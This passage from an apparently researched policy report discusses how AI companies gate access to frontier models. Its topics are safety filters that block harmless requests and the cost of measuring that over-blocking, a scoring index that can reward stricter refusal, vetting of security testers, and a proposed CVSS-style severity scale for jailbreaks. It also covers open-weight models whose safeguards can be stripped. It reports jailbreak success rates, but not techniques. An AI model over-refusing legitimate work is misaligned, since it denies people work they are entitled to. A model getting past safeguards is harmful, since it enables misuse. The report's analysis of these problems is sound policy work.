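Companies could make their filters more accurate, publish the share of harmless requests they still block in each subject, and let outsiders check the figures.

Checking how often the filter blocks harmless questions would be cheap. Sending 10,000 harmless biology questions of 100 tokens each to Claude Fable 5.2, and getting answers of 500 tokens, would cost about $200 at the model's current prices. If the filter blocked 1% of the questions, the tester could be fairly confident that the true rate for such questions was between 0.8% and 1.2%. Paying biologists to write the questions and confirm that they are harmless would cost more.

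Most outside testers measure the opposite error, which is failing to block harmful requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has published reports on 78 model releases, and its chemical and biological tests estimate how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to succeed. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared four companies' safeguards, found large differences in what it would cost to break them, and proposed a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use. A company could improve its results on either test just by blocking more requests.

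Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. This weighting can favor a stricter model. For example, if the first share counted twice as much as the second in a weighted average, a model that scored 95% on both would get 95. A stricter version that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 88% of harmless ones would get 95.3, although it blocked more than twice as many harmless requests.

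The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the dual-use requests that virologists and security testers are disputing with the companies.

Several powerful organisations support outside testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) would make government tests compulsory for the most advanced models. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). But a test of hacking ability doesn't count false alarms, and a compulsory test could delay a model's release for everyone.

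Narrower filters would mainly help people whose work is close to a dangerous subject but not part of it, such as doctors and ordinary programmers. They would also leave a smaller safety margin, which would make minor jailbreaks more dangerous. Publishing detailed error rates could show attackers which subjects have the loosest filters.

### Vetting with public rules and appeals

People who write exploits for a living need a reliable way to prove who they are, and better filters would not help them much. Under a fairer system, a company would publish its criteria for access, decide by a deadline, give reasons for a refusal, and let the applicant appeal to someone who had no part in the decision.

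A neutral body could check each applicant once and issue a credential that all developers accept. A freelance tester would then apply once instead of several times. The body would also have no commercial reason to favour one security firm over another.

The companies support parts of this. Microsoft wants to expand risk-based "Know Your Customer" checks, in which suppliers, like banks, examine customers more closely when the risk is greater. Anthropic has asked for a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases, so that defenders know what access they can count on. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage, a "defender's window", and should get advanced AI before offensive abilities become widespread. Slow or unpredictable approval would waste some of that time.

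However, adding identity checks can either widen or narrow access. More people get in if a company uses the checks to admit security testers to a stronger model, but some people will lose access if it starts requiring them for models that anyone with an e-mail address can use today.

Nothing like a neutral body for vetting users seems to exist yet, and the closest design handles reports of flaws in AI systems. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 specialists in fields including law, security and machine learning. The specialists found that many outside researchers don't report the flaws they discover, partly because they lack legal protection, or report them to only one of the developers affected. They propose legal terms that protect good-faith research and a Disclosure Coordination Center that passes standard reports to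 everyone concerned.

Independent researchers, small firms and foreign applicants would probably gain the most from clear rules, since they have the least influence with the companies. But any vetting system makes mistakes, and the number grows with the number of applicants. If one applicant in 1,000 intends harm and vetting catches 90% of them, one attacker would get in if 10,000 people applied, and ten would if 100,000 did. A shared credential would also be more valuable to steal, because it would unlock every company's models. If applications were approved automatically when reviewers missed a deadline, attackers could get in by flooding the reviewers with applications.

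### A shared scale for jailbreaks

When the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5, they had no common measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, it is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

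The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth of that gain | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
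| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance when there is no quick fix or when several jailbreaks work together, but they may not lower it.

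Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero because attackers could find the flaw with any scanner.

By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to the June ban would probably also score zero, since weaker models could reproduce its results. An agreed scale might have persuaded officials to wait. But the score depends on who compares the jailbroken model with the alternatives, and which alternatives they count. Each more capable open-weight model would also lower the scores of some jailbreaks, even though attackers as a whole would be better equipped.

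Developers currently have a lot of say in such judgements. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* complains that developers dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and set their own repair timetables, and that most exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It considers Anthropic's new reporting channel for Fable 5 unusually open, because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and may share their findings with other affected companies. But the channel covers only cyber jailbreaks and offers no payment for reports.

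The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to take on more of this work. CNAS (2026) proposes that officials collect reports of jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and respond in proportion. It also recommends monthly meetings between model providers, the National Security Agency and CAISI. Government officials would have no product of their own to defend, but a company might not regard CAISI as neutral either, because it belongs to the department that imposed the June ban.

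The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's original partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a CVSS-style rating based on the ability gained, its scope and how easy the jailbreak is to use. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers don't belong to it, and the proposal doesn't oblige any government to follow the scores.

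A shared scale for scoring jailbreaks would help every customer who might lose access to a model over a minor one. It would not loosen filters or get more applicants approved. The main danger is false confidence, because a developer might put off fixing a low-scoring jailbreak that later turns out to be part of a serious attack.

### Open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model avoid filters, vetting and sudden cut-offs, but they can also remove its safeguards. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers in its safety index, reasoning that a motivated attacker would do the same. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK's AISI, reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Every model was eventually jailbroken, but the time this took for some models rose from 10 minutes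 to 7 hours in six months as developers invested in defences. Developers can't add these defences to copies that people have already downloaded.

The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $2.2 million at the launch price of Nvidia's H100. Most users will therefore rent access from a hosting company. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter in which the Little Tech Association, a group of start-up founders and technology companies, pointed out that these hosts can verify customers, keep logs and limit the rate of requests. These measures would stop some casual misuse, but not an intelligence service that runs the model on its own chips.

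Companies that host open-weight models also make those models easier to ban. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It argued that running public weights on an American computer is different from using a service run from an adversary's territory, because the foreign developer has no continuing control over the downloaded copy. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, the Linux Foundation and others published a statement saying that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington that week.

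A ban could stop American companies from hosting a model or using it in government work, but it could not erase existing copies. It would hurt start-ups in particular. The letter cites a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. China could also stop its developers from publishing future weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise users to store the weights themselves and keep enough computing power to run them.

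Someone who depends on a single large model could also spread the work over many smaller ones. In *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues propose using "judge" models to rate thousands of specialised models and a "router" to send each request to the most suitable one. Several of them work for Martian, which develops such routers. Their system could reduce dependence on the largest companies for routine work, but it is less promising for tasks that only one or two frontier models can do.

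Of the proposals, open weights would help the widest range of users, including researchers, start-ups and countries that fear another cut-off. They also carry the greatest risk of permanent harm, because a developer can't take weights back after publishing them.

### Public computing and a research commons

Konwinski wants to build a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, leading models and technical support. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. In June 2026, researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create one.

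Existing public programmes give an idea of how far this could go. The UK has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five large data centres that it calls gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski give these sizes:

| Installation | Size |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, the UK's main public AI supercomputer | About 5 megawatts |
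| All UK public AI computing, about January 2026 | About 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations per second |
| One planned EU gigafactory | About 100,000 chips |
| A private cluster of 100,000 chips | 130 to 180 megawatts, $3 billion to $5 billion |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | About 550,000 chips |

A frontier training run of 10²⁷ operations would take the UK's public computers about 3.8 years if they did nothing else and ran at 40% of their peak speed. The same run would cost about $1.4 billion on rented H100s. At a peak speed of 40 exaFLOPS, roughly what the twentyfold expansion implies, the public computers would still need about two years.

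A single EU gigafactory could complete a frontier training run in less than a year. But the compute used in such runs grows about fivefold a year, so an equivalent run two years later would need about 25 times as much. A public data centre also serves many users, few of whom would accept being shut out for months while one group trained a model. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards better designs. DeepSeek's success with a small budget gives this hope some support.

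Dependence on American suppliers is a bigger problem for Europe than expensive electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds its own data centre may still need a US licence for the chips. Woodward and Rogoyski also list the price of European industrial electricity, about twice the American price, as a handicap. It is probably a small one, since power is a minor cost at a large AI data centre.

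Public computing is much more useful for studying and adapting models than for matching the largest training runs. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and that independent testing costs tens of millions a year. A university group could use public computers to examine an open-weight model's internal workings without asking any company. To do the same with Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, it would also need the weights, which only Anthropic or OpenAI can provide.

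If a commons built frontier models and published the weights, it would create the same risks as other open-weight models. If it kept them private, its committee would have to decide who could use them, as companies do now. A commons would at least spread those decisions more widely, and it might find dangers the companies had missed.

### Duties to customers and allies

A customer can pass every safety check and still lose access for commercial reasons. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases. In 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. It later cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

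Brookings supports a rule, first recommended in a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report, against unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar situations. If two companies built legal research tools on Claude, and one of them competed with a tool that Anthropic sells, Anthropic would have to offer both the same models on the same terms. It could still refuse a customer for a good reason, such as evidence of fraud. The rule's effect would depend largely on whether a company that trains its own frontier model counts as being in a similar situation to one that only builds applications.

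Current US antitrust law is unlikely to require this, because even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. Congress would have to pass a law like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill, and Brookings doesn't expect Congress to do so. Brookings also acknowledges that cutting off an application developer may not work at the moment, because the developer can switch to another company or to a cheap Chinese open-weight model.

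The rule would mostly help companies that build products on other companies' models. It would not help an unvetted security tester, since the filters treat all such testers alike. It also would not prevent a change that affects everyone equally. Hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how they connected to GPT-3.5, according to an earlier Brookings essay.

A duty to serve competitors could make distillation harder to stop, because a provider might have to keep serving a customer it suspected while it gathered proof. A security exception would reduce that risk but give the provider an excuse to exclude a competitor, so someone independent would have to check its reasons.

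Allied countries need a commitment from the US government, since no duty on Anthropic would have kept Fable 5 online when the Commerce Department ordered the ban. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that allies negotiate for published criteria, consultation before a cut-off, exemptions and remedies, as they do for supplies of energy and weapons. Allies may have to make concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

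A government could break its promise in a crisis, so Woodward and Rogoyski treat guaranteed access as one layer of a broader strategy. The other layers are domestic computers for running models, open-weight fallbacks, shared regional facilities, training for specialists, and basic cyber security. For important services, they recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight model stored domestically. Operators should regularly practise switching to it. A hospital that had prepared this way would have a weaker model after a cut-off like the one in June, but it could keep working.

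In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single cut-off, and nobody has tested an access guarantee in a real emergency. A duty to consult allies could delay the response to a dangerous jailbreak, and each additional foreign organisation with a Mythos-class model gives spies another place to steal access. Guaranteeing access only for allied security agencies, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure would be safer. Woodward and Rogoyski would have countries with little money put patching and other basic security first, because they think it almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model.
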